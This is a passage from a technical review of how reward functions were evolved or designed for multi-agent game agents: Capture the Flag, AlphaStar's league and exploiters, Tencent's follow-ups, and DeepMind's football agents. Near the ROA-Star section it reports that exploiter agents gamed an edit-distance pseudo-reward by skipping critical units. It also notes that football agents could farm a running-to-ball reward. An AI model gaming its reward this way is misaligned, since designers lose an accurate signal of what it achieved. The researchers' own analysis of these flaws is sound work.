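Here a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Red should guard when it leads and attack when it trails. But 0.5a − 0.4b is the same in both cases, so any choice of a and b favours the same action whether red is ahead or behind. A larger penalty for blue's captures would make the player guard when it leads, but also when it trails. With a table of this kind, evolution could at best find a compromise between the two situations.

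### A horizon of about seven seconds

PBT tuned the learning rate, the weights on the side tasks and several settings of the agent's memory, but not the discount factor γ, which Jaderberg and colleagues set at 0.99. A common measure of a learner's time horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which here gives 100 steps. At 15 steps a second, that is just under seven seconds of a five-minute match.

| Delay before the reward | Steps | Share of the reward that remains |
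|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 105 | 0.35 |
| 20 seconds | 300 | 0.05 |
| 1 minute | 900 | 0.0001 |
| 5 minutes | 4,500 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |

Discounting shrinks even the reward for captures, which win matches. Suppose a player is about to touch the opposing flag and will need twenty seconds to carry it home. With the Quake points, the pick-up is worth 1 to the player, while the capture, discounted over those twenty seconds, is worth 6 × 0.05, or about 0.3. For the two to count equally at that moment, a capture would need to be worth about twenty times as many points as a pick-up. Once the player is carrying the flag, the capture may still be the largest reward within reach, and its discounted value grows with every step towards home. Discounting does the most harm when a smaller reward is closer, such as one for tagging an opponent on the way.

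A reward for the result would be of almost no use to such a learner for most of the match. Suppose the list had a fourteenth event, winning, that gave a reward of 1 at the end. At the opening step, it would add 2 × 10⁻²⁰ to the return. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so adding that amount to a return near 1 would not change the stored number. Half a minute before the end, the win would still add only about 0.01. A larger reward would not solve the problem, because a win would have to give about 4 × 10¹⁹ to add 1 to the return at the opening step, and that would far outweigh every other reward near the end of the match.

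This calculation may also apply to the comparison agents, which learned nothing from match results alone. Jaderberg and colleagues list only one discount factor in their training details. If those agents used it too, the discounted value of the result was close to zero until the last half minute of a match. The experiment shows that this learner needed other rewards. It is weaker evidence on whether a learner with a discount factor much closer to 1 could have learned from results, though that learner would still have faced the credit assignment problem.

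The result of a match therefore influenced the agents mainly through selection, which had no discount. A good defensive move in the first minute could help an agent's rating as much as one in the last minute. But selection was slow and crude. Over the 1,000 matches of a burn-in period, an agent took 4.5 million steps and received about 1,400 network updates, all based on its internal reward and the side tasks. PBT could then use the results of those matches, combined into a rating, to decide whether the agent kept its network and table or copied another agent's.

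## What the evolved rewards did in Capture the Flag

The FTW agents learned to beat experienced human players, but it is hard to say how much the evolved rewards contributed. Jaderberg and colleagues changed the agents' opponents, rewards and memory together, and the result of the one comparison that changed only the rewards has two possible explanations.

### Ratings and matches against people

Jaderberg and colleagues saved copies of the agents during training and entered them in evaluation matches with simpler versions of the agent, people, and the scripted bots that come with Quake III Arena. They drew the teams at random and set the second-strongest bot's rating at 1,000. On this scale, the average human rated about 1,050, strong humans just over 1,300 and the finished agents just under 1,600, according to the games site PCGamesN. In the chart accompanying DeepMind's 2019 announcement,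 the agents pass the average human after about 100,000 of their 450,000 training matches and strong humans after about 180,000. Agents that learned from Quake points by self-play levelled off below the strong humans, and those that learned from match results alone stayed near random play, at about 500.

The human ratings come from 40 people with experience of first-person games, who played in five tournaments of eight. Each person played two matches against a mid-level bot, then seven with random teammates and opponents. Players did not know which of the others were agents and could not talk to each other. Seven matches are too few to rate one person, so Jaderberg and colleagues pooled the top fifth as "strong" and everyone else as "average". Grouping people by their results probably overrates the strong group a little, since some of its eight members will have been lucky.

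On average, a pair of humans captured 16 fewer flags per match than a pair of agents. No all-human pair beat two agents, but teams of one human and one agent did so 5% of the time. That fits the ratings, since replacing one agent with an average human lowers a team's rating by about 550 points, which implies a 4% chance of winning.

Some of the agents' advantage came from accuracy and reaction speed. They hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for humans, and tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for humans. Humans had a sharper picture and finer controls, and they made 17% of their tags from long range, where the agents made almost none. When Jaderberg and colleagues randomly cancelled some of the agents' tags, reducing their accuracy to about 40%, the agents still won 90% of their matches against mid-level bots, down from 100%.

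For the 2019 announcement, Jaderberg and colleagues also trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds, or four steps of play, late. Strong humans won 21% of their matches against these delayed agents, and intermediate players won 12%. Testers looking for weaknesses to exploit won 30%. The delayed agents made about as many tags as the humans but picked up, captured and recovered more flags, so their lead did not depend on fast reactions alone.

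In 2018, two professional games testers, who could talk to each other, played as a team against a fixed pair of agents without the delay. They first played on a single complicated map that the agents had not seen in training. After six hours they could win consistently, having drawn maps of the agents' preferred routes and coordinated their flag runs to avoid them. When the map changed every match, as it did in training, the testers won 25% of matches and drew 6.3%, even after twelve hours of practice. IEEE Spectrum noted that the fixed-map result appeared in a supplementary document and not in the *Science* paper itself.

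The agents' networks were frozen, so they could not adapt to opponents who had learned their habits. Training had also put little pressure on them to vary their routes, because an opponent who noticed a favourite route on one map would play the next match on another. Selection favoured agents that won under training conditions, which did not include a fixed map like the testers'.

### How three of the weights changed

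Jaderberg and colleagues published how three of the thirteen reward weights changed during training. Early on, the agents had a large weight on picking up the opposing team's flag. This weight later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for the opposing team capturing a flag both doubled.

The pick-up weight fell, as the optimal reward theory predicts for players that are getting better at captures. The other two weights rose, which also makes sense because a team that scores regularly still has to stop its opponents from scoring.

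However, the weights could have changed this much without any selection for better rewards. Suppose two weights have no effect on winning, and each has a 5% chance of changing by 20% whenever one agent copies another. After 100 copyings along a line of descent, the ratio between the two weights would have changed by a factor of two or more in about a quarter of cases, and after 450, the most that the burn-in period allows, in about 60%. Averaging over the thirty agents would not remove the effect, because agents that keep copying one another share recent ancestors. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if several separate populations showed the same three shifts, but the published curves follow a single population.

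The curves also show relative magnitudes. If "relative" means a share of the whole table, a weight's curve can rise even if the weight never mutates. For example, suppose a pick-up has a weight of 13 and each of the other twelve events has a weight of 1, or 4% of the total. If the pick-up weight falls to 0.5, each of those shares doubles to 8%. The real pick-up weight may have fallen much less, but its fall could still explain part of the observed doubling.

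Jaderberg and colleagues connect the weights to changes in behaviour. They cut recorded matches into two-second pieces, described each piece by 56 yes-or-no features such as who held which flag, and had a program sort the pieces into 32 clusters. Three of these clusters appear beside the reward curves:

- Waiting in the opposing base for the flag to reappear, which the agents discovered early.
- Following a teammate, which became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared.
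- Defending the home base, which became common again towards the end.

Jaderberg and colleagues describe the late rise in home defence as consistent with the larger penalty for captures by the opposing team. The simplest explanation is that the growing penalty led agents to learn, through reinforcement learning, to guard their flag, and that agents that guarded it won more often.

The timing fits other explanations equally well. As the population improved, opponents became better at stealing flags, so defence mattered more. That alone could have led the agents to defend more, even with a fixed penalty, while selection separately raised the penalty. Or a network that happened to defend well may have spread through the population along with its reward table. Stronger attackers in the recordings cannot explain the change, because the analysis used matches against the same mid-level bots throughout.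 Home defence was also a return to behaviour the agents had shown before the penalty reached its final size, which counts against a simple link between the two.

The discount factor weakens the proposed mechanism. With γ at 0.99, a reward or penalty loses half its value for every 69 steps (4.6 seconds) of delay. Doubling the penalty therefore has the same effect on a player's return as bringing the opposing capture 4.6 seconds closer. If blue has stolen the flag and is 20 seconds from home, the coming capture counts for only 5% of its penalty. Doubling the penalty raises this to 10% of the original penalty.

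A red player has more immediate reasons to guard its base than the capture penalty. It is penalised as soon as a blue player picks up the red flag and rewarded as soon as it tags an intruder. The tagging reward doubled over the same period, so it may explain the defence at least as well as the capture penalty does. The three published curves do not include the weight for opposing pick-ups.

The evolved rewards were not enough on their own to produce the early habit of waiting in the opposing base. An agent with a large reward for pick-ups could benefit from waiting there, since the flag reappears in the base after each capture. But Jaderberg and colleagues saw this behaviour only in agents with the two-timescale memory, in which one part of the network updates at every step and another only every few steps. Agents with evolved rewards and a simpler memory did not do it.

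To separate these explanations, researchers could make several copies of the population midway through training, then keep the capture penalty at its old value in half of them and double it in the rest. If the populations with the doubled penalty then defended more, the penalty would be a cause of the defence. Jaderberg and colleagues report no such experiment.

### Evolved rewards against Quake points

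The main comparison, between the full agent and self-play with Quake points, doesn't isolate the effect of the evolved reward table, because the full agent also trained against a population instead of itself and had a two-timescale memory with an external store. Jaderberg and colleagues also trained intermediate versions that separate these changes.

They tested the versions on "fetch", which is Capture the Flag without opponents. Two copies of the same agent had five minutes to bring home as many flags as they could, on indoor maps they had not seen before. None of the agents in this table had trained on fetch. Each score is an average from a test of ten thousand matches.

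| Agent | Training partners | Reward | Memory | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with Quake points | Itself | Quake points | Simple | 9 |
| PBT with Quake points | Population | Quake points | Simple | 14 |
| FTW without two-timescale memory | Population | Evolved table | Simple | 23 |
| Full FTW | Population | Evolved table | Two-timescale | 37 |

The closest test of the evolved rewards compares two versions that, according to Jaderberg and colleagues, had the same setup except that evolved rewards replaced the Quake points in one of them. The version with Quake points scored 14 flags, the same as the scripted bots, and the version with evolved rewards scored 23. Both trained in populations, and PBT tuned the hyperparameters of both. The gain is therefore unlikely to come from better opponents, better-tuned learning rates or a better memory. Adding the new memory produced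 a similar proportional gain, as each change multiplied the score by about 1.6.

Fetch is an indirect measure of what the rewards did, though. Without opponents, nobody can tag anyone or steal a flag, so only four of the thirteen events can happen: a pick-up or a capture, by the player or its teammate. The test measures how well a pair finds its way around and divides the work. Defence doesn't raise the score, and an agent that had learned to stay at its base and guard its flag would score worse. Evolved rewards could therefore have helped either more or less in real matches than in fetch.

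Two further versions trained on fetch, with a fixed, hand-written reward of 1 for each pick-up and each capture. The version with the simple memory scored 30 flags and the one with the two-timescale memory scored 44, each seven more than the matching agent trained on the full game with the evolved reward table. These two versions had also practised the exact task in the test, so their higher scores don't show that the fixed reward would work better in the full game.

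The scores also don't measure how much the training results depended on luck. Ten thousand matches give a precise average for one trained agent, but a second population trained the same way might score differently. A fair estimate of the gain would need several populations of each kind.

### The control that is missing

The evolved table replaced Quake points with weights that could adapt to the results of matches. It also covered the seven events for which Quake gives no points, including all five bad ones.

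The longer list could matter a great deal before any weight evolves. Take two matches in which one red player makes all of red's captures, and count only the rewards for captures, without discounting:

| Result | Reward in Quake points | Reward with every weight at +1 or −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 draw | 30 | 0 |
| 4–0 win | 24 | 4 |

With Quake points, the player earns more from the draw than from the win, because blue's captures don't reduce its score. The simplest possible thirteen-event table reverses this without any evolution, because the designers listed opposing captures and marked them as bad.

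The reported ablations lack a control population that trains on all thirteen events with fixed rewards, for example +1 for every good event and −1 for every bad one. This population would keep the simple memory, and PBT would still tune its other hyperparameters.

If its agents scored about 23 flags in fetch, the longer list of events would explain the whole gain, with no measurable contribution from evolving the weights on this test. A score of about 14 would mean the gain came entirely from evolution, and a score of 20 would mean the list accounted for six of the nine extra flags. The same comparison in real matches would be more informative, because that is where the penalties matter and because winning is the outer criterion.

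The overall size of the rewards also affects learning, so a fixed table could do badly just because its numbers are too small. PBT can partly correct for this by adjusting hyperparameters, but testing the fixed table at several scales would be safer.

Even if the evolved table clearly beat the fixed one, the reason could be uncertain. Evolution may have found a better balance between the events, or the benefit may have come from changing the weights during training, with pick-ups worth more early on and less later. Training a new population from the start with the final evolved table would help distinguish these explanations. In a similar test in the 2017 PBT experiments, settings that changed during training did better, but that test did not involve a table of event rewards.

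A third possibility is that different reward tables made the agents play differently, which gave each agent more varied teammates and opponents. In a population rewarded with Quake points, all thirty agents earn the same reward for the same event. One could test this explanation by giving each agent its own fixed thirteen-event table and comparing that population with one whose agents all share a single fixed table.

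For now, the comparison shows only that, in this game, a full list of events with hand-chosen signs and evolved weights worked better than the default points. It doesn't show whether the evolution was necessary. Agents trained on match results alone failed, but that doesn't show evolution was necessary either, because a fixed thirteen-event table would also give frequent rewards.

### Later uses of the method

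No one seems to have replicated or reanalyzed the comparison between Quake points and evolved rewards, including in 2025 and 2026. Later work has mostly adopted the method and tested something else.

The closest follow-up in the same game is the memory experiment by Stooke and colleagues. Every version of their agent had evolved rewards, so the results don't isolate what those rewards contributed.

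*Sample Factory* (2020), which presents a fast training system, applied a similar method to duels in Doom. Eight agents received rewards for kills and new weapons, and penalties for dying or losing armour. Every five million frames, PBT randomly altered the settings, including the reward weights, of the bottom 70% of the population. An agent whose win rate was less than half that of the best agent copied the best agent's network and settings. The outer criterion was 1 for outscoring the opponent and 0 for a draw or loss.

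The best agent from this population then played 100 matches against the best agent from a population that had trained against scripted bots. It won 78, lost 3 and drew 19. But the populations differed in their outer criterion as well as their opponents, because PBT had judged the bot-trained agents by total kills once they were winning every match. *Sample Factory* attributes the result to the bot-trained agent adapting too closely to one type of opponent. The comparison included no population with fixed reward weights.

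The eight agents in the Doom experiment trained for 2.5 billion frames each on a single server with 36 processor cores and four graphics cards. Repeating the experiment with several populations whose reward weights evolve and several whose weights are frozen would take a few more runs on a similar machine.

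## How AlphaStar gave its agents different objectives

DeepMind announced two versions of AlphaStar, its StarCraft II system, in 2019. In the January version, some agents had internal rewards for things other than winning, but DeepMind published little about these rewards. In the October version, which DeepMind described in detail, agents differed mainly in the opponents they trained against.

StarCraft II is a war game for two players. Each plays one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. Players start with a small base and a few workers, then gather resources and build an army. A player who loses every building loses the match. A match lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. Players see only what their own units can see. No single strategy is best, because an army that beats one kind of army may lose to another, as in rock-paper-scissors.

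### The January version

In December 2018, agents from the first version of AlphaStar beat the professional players Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's January announcement of these results, describes the training. The agents first learned to imitate human games. They then played one another for 14 days in a league, a growing pool of current agents and frozen copies of earlier ones. All of them played Protoss against Protoss on a single map.

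Each agent had its own learning objective to keep the league varied. The objective specified which competitors the agent should beat and any "internal motivations that bias how the agent plays". One agent might have to beat a particular competitor, and another might have to beat a range of competitors while building more of a certain unit. These objectives changed during training. In notes on the system, Yekun (2019) describes the internal motivations as an intrinsic reward function that expresses preferences, for example over types of unit.

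Most agents earned reward only for the result. At least one earned 1 for a win and 2 for a win in which it had built a disruptor, a Protoss unit with a powerful area attack. This bonus adds nothing in a lost match, but it can still make a weaker strategy earn more reward. Suppose the agent wins 60% of its matches without disruptors and 40% with them, and a loss earns 0. It averages 0.6 without disruptors and 0.8 with them. Building disruptors earns more on average as long as the agent's win rate with them is more than half its win rate without them.

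DeepMind still judged agents by whether they won. To play the professionals, it chose agents from the league's Nash distribution, the mixture of agents that is hardest to exploit. No agent in the league should beat this mixture more than half the time. An agent that built disruptors and usually lost would have been unlikely to be chosen. But an agent could enter the mixture by beating opponents that the others struggled with, so an unusual internal reward could be useful if it led to a strategy that was both unusual and effective.

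DeepMind did not list the internal motivations, give the sizes of the rewards or explain how the objectives changed. The following month, Irpan called most of the details vague in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*. Irpan understood each agent to have a slightly different reward function, which in some cases included rewards for exploiting specific other agents.

A DeepMind patent application, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Matchmaking Policies* (Silver, Vinyals and Jaderberg, 2020), describes a possible mechanism. In it, settings determine whether a learning agent has an internal reward and how to compute it. When the system freezes a copy of the agent, it can change these settings and the agent's choice of opponents to encourage exploration. The application does not describe keeping or discarding an internal reward according to how many matches the agent wins with it. It also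 draws on filings from January and August 2019 and covers robots and vehicles as well as games, so it doesn't establish what the January agents used. Their rewards may have evolved much as those in Capture the Flag did, but the published descriptions don't show this.

### Training on the match result

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the later version of AlphaStar. This version reached Grandmaster, the top level of StarCraft II's online rankings, with each of the game's three races.

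AlphaStar's main reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting. The return is therefore the same at every step of a match, and the value function estimates the expected result. If an agent has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing, its value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, whether one minute remains or ten. With the discount factor used for the Capture the Flag agents, a reward at the end of the match would have added almost nothing to the return at the start.

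Without discounting, a game's result counts in full for its opening actions, but it still doesn't show which of the thousands of actions mattered. Imitating human games before reinforcement learning helped with this. Each agent learned from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, and imitation alone produced agents that ranked above 84% of human players. Such agents play reasonably competently, so the results of matches between them contain some information about which strategies work.

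During reinforcement learning, agents also received a penalty when their action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation policy. Their training objective therefore included staying close to human play as well as winning.

### Following a sampled strategy

The main agents, which DeepMind trained to become its strongest players, had a further objective. From each recorded game, Vinyals and colleagues extracted a summary of the player's strategy, called z. It lists the first 20 buildings and units in the order the player made them, and records which units, buildings, effects and upgrades were present during the game. During training, an agent often received a z from a randomly chosen human game as an extra input to its network. Its policy was then

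π(a | s, z)

the probability of action a given everything the agent has observed and done so far, s, and the strategy z.

Pseudo-rewards encouraged the agent to follow z. For the build order, they depended on the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into another. If z begins with a pylon, a gateway, an assimilator and a nexus, and the agent builds a pylon, a gateway and a nexus, the distance is 1 because inserting the assimilator would make the lists match. For the other part of z, the pseudo-rewards depended on the Hamming distance, the number of entries that differ. If z includes stalkers and observers but no disruptors or dark templars, and the agent builds stalkers and dark templars, two of these four entries differ, those for observers and dark templars.

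Each type of pseudo-reward was active with a probability of 25%. If there were two types, switched on independently, both would be off 56% of the time (0.75²). The network had a separate value function for each type, besides the one that predicted the result, so switching a pseudo-reward on or off did not disturb that prediction.

Training combined the separate signals in a weighted sum, so winning and following z could conflict. Suppose z includes dark templars, which are invisible, but the agent learns that its opponent can detect them. Changing plan would raise the expected result by 0.10 but lower the expected pseudo-reward by 0.30. If the pseudo-reward has weight w, training favours the change only if 0.10 is greater than 0.30w, so w must be below one third.

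The pseudo-rewards also lack the guarantee that Ng, Harada and Russell proved for potential-based shaping. That guarantee requires the potential to be zero once the match is over. Even if an agent received the pseudo-rewards step by step, as reductions in its distance from z, different policies would finish at different distances.

Unlike the evolved event weights in Capture the Flag, z was visible to the agent and changed from game to game, so the same network learned to pursue many different strategies. The agent also trained without z, which let it choose its own strategy, and it played against people online this way. In those games it reached ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, above 99.8% of ranked players.

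### Main agents and exploiters

The league trained twelve agents for 44 days. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, all of which started from the imitation policy. The system regularly added frozen copies of the agents to the league as opponents, creating almost 900 players in all.

DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (2019), published in October, compares the exploiters to friends who help someone practise. Such friends try to expose the player's flaws, and do not need to be good at beating everyone else. The rules for the three roles were as follows:

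| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 35% self-play, 50% all past players, 15% past players that cause it trouble | Current main agents, or their past copies if it is losing badly | All past players |
| When a copy joins the league | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
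| Reset to the imitation policy | Never | After every copy | After 25% of copies |

The main agent played the remaining 15% of its matches against past main exploiters and earlier main agents that it could no longer beat. If there were none, it used those matches for self-play. A main exploiter with less than a 20% chance of beating the current main agents played half its matches against their past copies, so that it had some opponents it could learn to beat.

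Each agent trained at about 50,000 steps a second, so two billion steps took about 11 hours. A reset discarded what an exploiter had learned since the imitation stage, which gave it a chance to find a different strategy. Its old strategy stayed in the league as a frozen opponent.

Leaving aside the pseudo-rewards and the imitation penalty, one formula gives the objective of any agent A in the league:

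objective of A = Σ P(B) × E[result of A against B], summed over opponents B

P(B) is the probability that agent A meets opponent B. A win counts the same in every role, and the roles differ in P(B). Exploiters played to win each match, although DeepMind writes that in the league "playing to win is insufficient". A main exploiter received reward for beating a main agent, with no extra reward for making that agent stronger. The main agent improved because it later trained against frozen copies of the exploiter.

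The roles also differed somewhat in their rewards. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), which describes a later StarCraft II project at the Chinese company Tencent, notes that only AlphaStar's main agents used z. The main agents, which were meant to beat everyone, therefore had rewards for following human strategies, while the exploiters were rewarded only for the result of the game.

DeepMind's researchers designed these roles and fixed the numbers in the table. Under the rules, agents did not copy one another's objectives or randomly change their own. Match results affected which opponents an agent met and when a copy of it joined the league, but not what earned reward. The October version therefore lacked the outer search over rewards that the Capture the Flag agents had. This design does not settle whether an exploiter holds its role as a goal.

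### How the league chose opponents

When agents played past players, the league usually favoured opponents that were hard for them to beat. The probability that agent A met frozen opponent B was

P(B) = f(chance that A beats B) / Σ f(chance that A beats C), summed over every candidate C

The function f gives each opponent a weight, and each weight is divided by their total to give a probability. The usual choice was f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is A's chance of winning and a larger p puts more weight on the hardest opponents. Vinyals and colleagues call this prioritised fictitious self-play. Ordinary fictitious self-play draws all past players with equal probability.

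Suppose agent A has three possible opponents and beats them 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With p = 2, their weights are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64, which add up to 0.90. Dividing each weight by 0.90 gives the third column below.

| A's chance of winning | Equal probabilities | (1 − x)ᵖ with p = 2 | (1 − x)ᵖ with p = 1 | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 7% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 36% | 50% |
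| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 57% | 32% |

The last column shows an alternative weighting that favours opponents close to the agent's own level. Main exploiters used it against past copies of main agents, and main agents used it when they were struggling.

The choice of opponents changes what is worth learning, even though a win always earns 1. Suppose A can raise its chance of beating either the first opponent from 0.9 to 1.0 or the third from 0.2 to 0.3. If A faces each opponent with equal probability, either change raises its average win rate by 3.3 percentage points. With p = 2, improving against the first opponent adds about 0.1 points, while improving against the third adds about 7.1.

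The objective also changes as A improves. If A's chance of beating the third opponent rises to 0.5, the second and third opponents each get 49% of the matches. With a high p, the agent has to improve against its worst opponent before it can gain much from improving against others. An agent that trained against all past players equally could have a high average win rate while still losing badly to one rare strategy.

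### Effects of opponents and human data

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the system in a smaller setting, Protoss against Protoss on one map, with up to ten billion training steps. They rated the resulting agents on an Elo scale on which a bot that never acts scores 0.

| League | Main agents' Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
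| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance is one league's expected score against another when each uses its least exploitable mixture of players. By both measures, each type of exploiter helped, and the league as a whole became much harder to exploit. But adding exploiters also meant training more agents, so the comparison does not show that exploiters are a better use of computing power than extra main agents.

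A second test, run without exploiters, compared ways of choosing opponents for main agents. The last column shows the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, favouring hard ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
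| Half self-play, half hard past players | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play produced strong agents that forgot how to beat some of their old versions. Adding past players largely fixed this without lowering the rating.

Human data made the largest difference. In the next table, the last three agents add the parts one after another.

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
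| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| With the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| With z as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent finished below the game's "very easy" bot, which was rated 418. As in Capture the Flag, the match result alone was too little for an agent that began with no knowledge of the game. When the agent started from imitation, reinforcement learning added only 84 points to its rating. Adding the penalty for departing from human play raised the rating by another 380.

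Adding z raised the rating by 140 points, but this gain combines the effect of the pseudo-rewards with the effect of giving the network a strategy as input. A test to separate the two would give two agents the same z and reward only one for following it. The gain might also have been larger without the penalty, since z and the penalty both kept the agent close to human strategies.

The full league's matches suggest that exploiters specialised. The league had about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, whereas an exploiter's strategy might work against some players and fail against others. The roles and resets were enough to produce this variety, without separate rewards for particular units.

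### Later exploiters with strategies of their own

Main exploiters became less successful as AlphaStar's training went on. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. But the exploiters might also have become worse at finding the remaining weaknesses, since each trained for only about a day before restarting from the imitation policy.

Later work at Tencent supports the second explanation, at least for smaller leagues. Han and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league for Zerg players, with a system that generated training data at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. Within a few days, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks. Exploiters that restarted from the imitation-trained model could hardly catch up with it.

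Han and colleagues then gave exploiters different starting points. They trained six extra imitation policies, each on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy. Instead of restarting, some exploiters could also continue from an earlier exploiter that had won between 20% and 50% of its matches against the main agent. Passing on networks this way is a form of selection, but it did not evolve a reward. In week-long tests, the new exploiters used a wider range of units and the main agent became stronger. With two further changes to the main agent's training, the final system won all 24 of its games against two Master-level players and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters, the next level up.

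*TStarBot-X* is inconsistent about the rewards of the exploiters that started from specialised imitation policies. In one passage they receive only the win-loss reward, but in another they also receive pseudo-rewards for following z. The tests therefore can't show whether the variety came from the starting policies alone or also from different rewards.

Huang, Wu and colleagues changed the exploiters' rewards directly in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023). In their reconstruction of AlphaStar, exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. They also noticed in AlphaStar's published games that Grandmasters had beaten it easily with unusual strategies, such as an early cannon attack. AlphaStar evidently still had weaknesses that its exploiters had not taught it to fix.

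The ROA-Star system gave many exploiters a fixed z to follow until the next reset. One kind received a strategy that the main agent often won with, and started from the main agent's current network so it could refine that strategy. The other kind received a strategy that the main agent executed poorly, and started from a network trained by imitation. Both kinds were rewarded for following their strategy as well as for winning.

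The second kind needed a different pseudo-reward because agents exploited the edit distance by building the common units in z and skipping the critical ones. Leaving one essential building out of a 20-item build order adds only one edit to the distance. Huang and colleagues instead rewarded only the correct items before the first mistake, so an agent that skipped the essential building earned nothing for the rest of the list.

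In five-day tests, giving exploiters random strategies made the main agent more robust than the AlphaStar reconstruction's, and choosing the strategies in these two ways made it more robust still. After ten days, the full system's main agent won 44% of its matches against its toughest opponent from the two leagues, compared with 1% for the reconstruction's main agent. This gap is larger partly because the full system also trained agents to predict what their opponents were building and rewarded them for scouting.

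Three professionals then played 20 matches each against the final ROA-Star agent, which had no z to follow. The agent won 10, 12 and 10 of these matches, and its win rate fell as the professionals learned how it played.

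## Which rewards selection favours in football and in social dilemmas

In the October version of AlphaStar, people set the agents' objectives. Two other DeepMind experiments from 2019 let rewards evolve, as in Capture the Flag, but used different scores to decide which rewards survived. In simulated football, agents survived if their teams won. In two games about shared resources, some rewards survived because they helped a single player earn more, and others because they helped a whole group earn more.

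### Four rewards for footballers

In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained 32 agents to play two-a-side football in a physics simulator. Each player has a round body with two arms. It can accelerate, turn and jump, and kicks the ball by spinning. A match ends at the first goal or after 45 seconds (900 steps).

The internal reward has four parts, or channels:

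- **Scoring:** a reward when the player's team scores.
- **Conceding:** a penalty when the other team scores.
- **Running to the ball:** the player's speed towards the ball, or zero if it is moving away.
- **Ball to goal:** the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal.

The first two channels give a reward at most once a match, while the other two can give one at every step. The reward for running to the ball has the same flaw as the simulated bicycle's reward, because a player can collect it repeatedly by backing away and running at the ball again. It is also the only channel that can set teammates against each other, because both teammates get the same reward for goals and for the ball's movement.

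Each channel j has its own weight αⱼ and its own discount factor γⱼ. The agent learns to raise

J = E[ Σⱼ αⱼ Σₜ γⱼᵗ rⱼ,ₜ ]

where rⱼ,ₜ is what channel j pays at step t. PBT tuned all eight numbers, whereas the Capture the Flag agents had one fixed discount factor.

Separate discounts let an agent plan far ahead for goals without also counting a long stream of small rewards. Suppose a goal earns 1 and running to the ball earns 0.02 per step. A player can score in five seconds, which ends the match, or spend the remaining thirty seconds running at the ball. Counting only these rewards, the two choices are worth:

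| Discount factors | Scoring in five seconds | Running at the ball for thirty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 for both | 0.37 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 for both | 0.00003 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 for goals, 0.9 for running | 0.37 | 0.2 |

Only the last combination favours scoring. Cutting the weight on running to a tenth would also work here, but it would weaken the signal from which a beginner learns to approach the ball.

Separate channels helped agents learn faster but did not clearly make them better. Against three fixed evaluation teams, agents with separate channels reached an average lead of 0.2 goals after 15 billion steps, while similar agents without them took 35 billion. The agents with separate channels later did worse than the others against the same teams, but they got the highest Elo rating in a tournament among the trained agents.

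### How the football rewards changed

Four agents drawn at random played each match, and the result changed their Elo ratings. From time to time, PBT compared an agent with another one chosen at random. If the first agent's expected win rate was below 47%, a gap of more than about 21 Elo points, it copied the other's network. It also had a 50% chance of copying each of the other agent's settings, including the reward weights and discounts. Each setting then had a 10% chance of changing by 20%.

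Because of this mixing, a good network often spread without its reward weights. This reduced a risk present in Capture the Flag, that a useless weight would become common just because it belonged to a strong player.

Liu and colleagues report three main changes in the rewards:

- The weight on running to the ball soon fell relative to the others.
- The penalty for conceding fell towards zero early in training, then rose again towards the end.
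- The discount factors for scoring, conceding and moving the ball towards goal rose, so agents took more distant rewards into account. The discount factor for running to the ball moved towards short-term reward.

The players' behaviour changed too. At first both teammates chased the ball. Later they spread out, and passes of more than ten metres became much more common.

In a separate passing test, one player had the ball, two opponents stood in front of it, and a teammate waited on the left or the right. Liu and colleagues tested the same agent at two stages of training, with 100 short episodes for each position of the teammate. After 5 billion steps, it completed no passes with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other, while opponents made 100 and 90 interceptions. After 80 billion steps, it completed 76 and 56 passes, and opponents made 24 and 27 interceptions.

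None of the four channels directly rewards passing. The later agent had also trained sixteen times as long against improving opponents, so the test does not show that the change in rewards caused the passing.

### Whether the rewards came to match the team's objective

Liu and colleagues claim that the agents' individual rewards came to align more with the team objective over time. Their game allows an unusually exact check of this claim, because a match ends with the first goal. With equal weights on scoring and conceding and no discounting, an agent's expected reward from those two channels is proportional to

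P(win) − P(loss)

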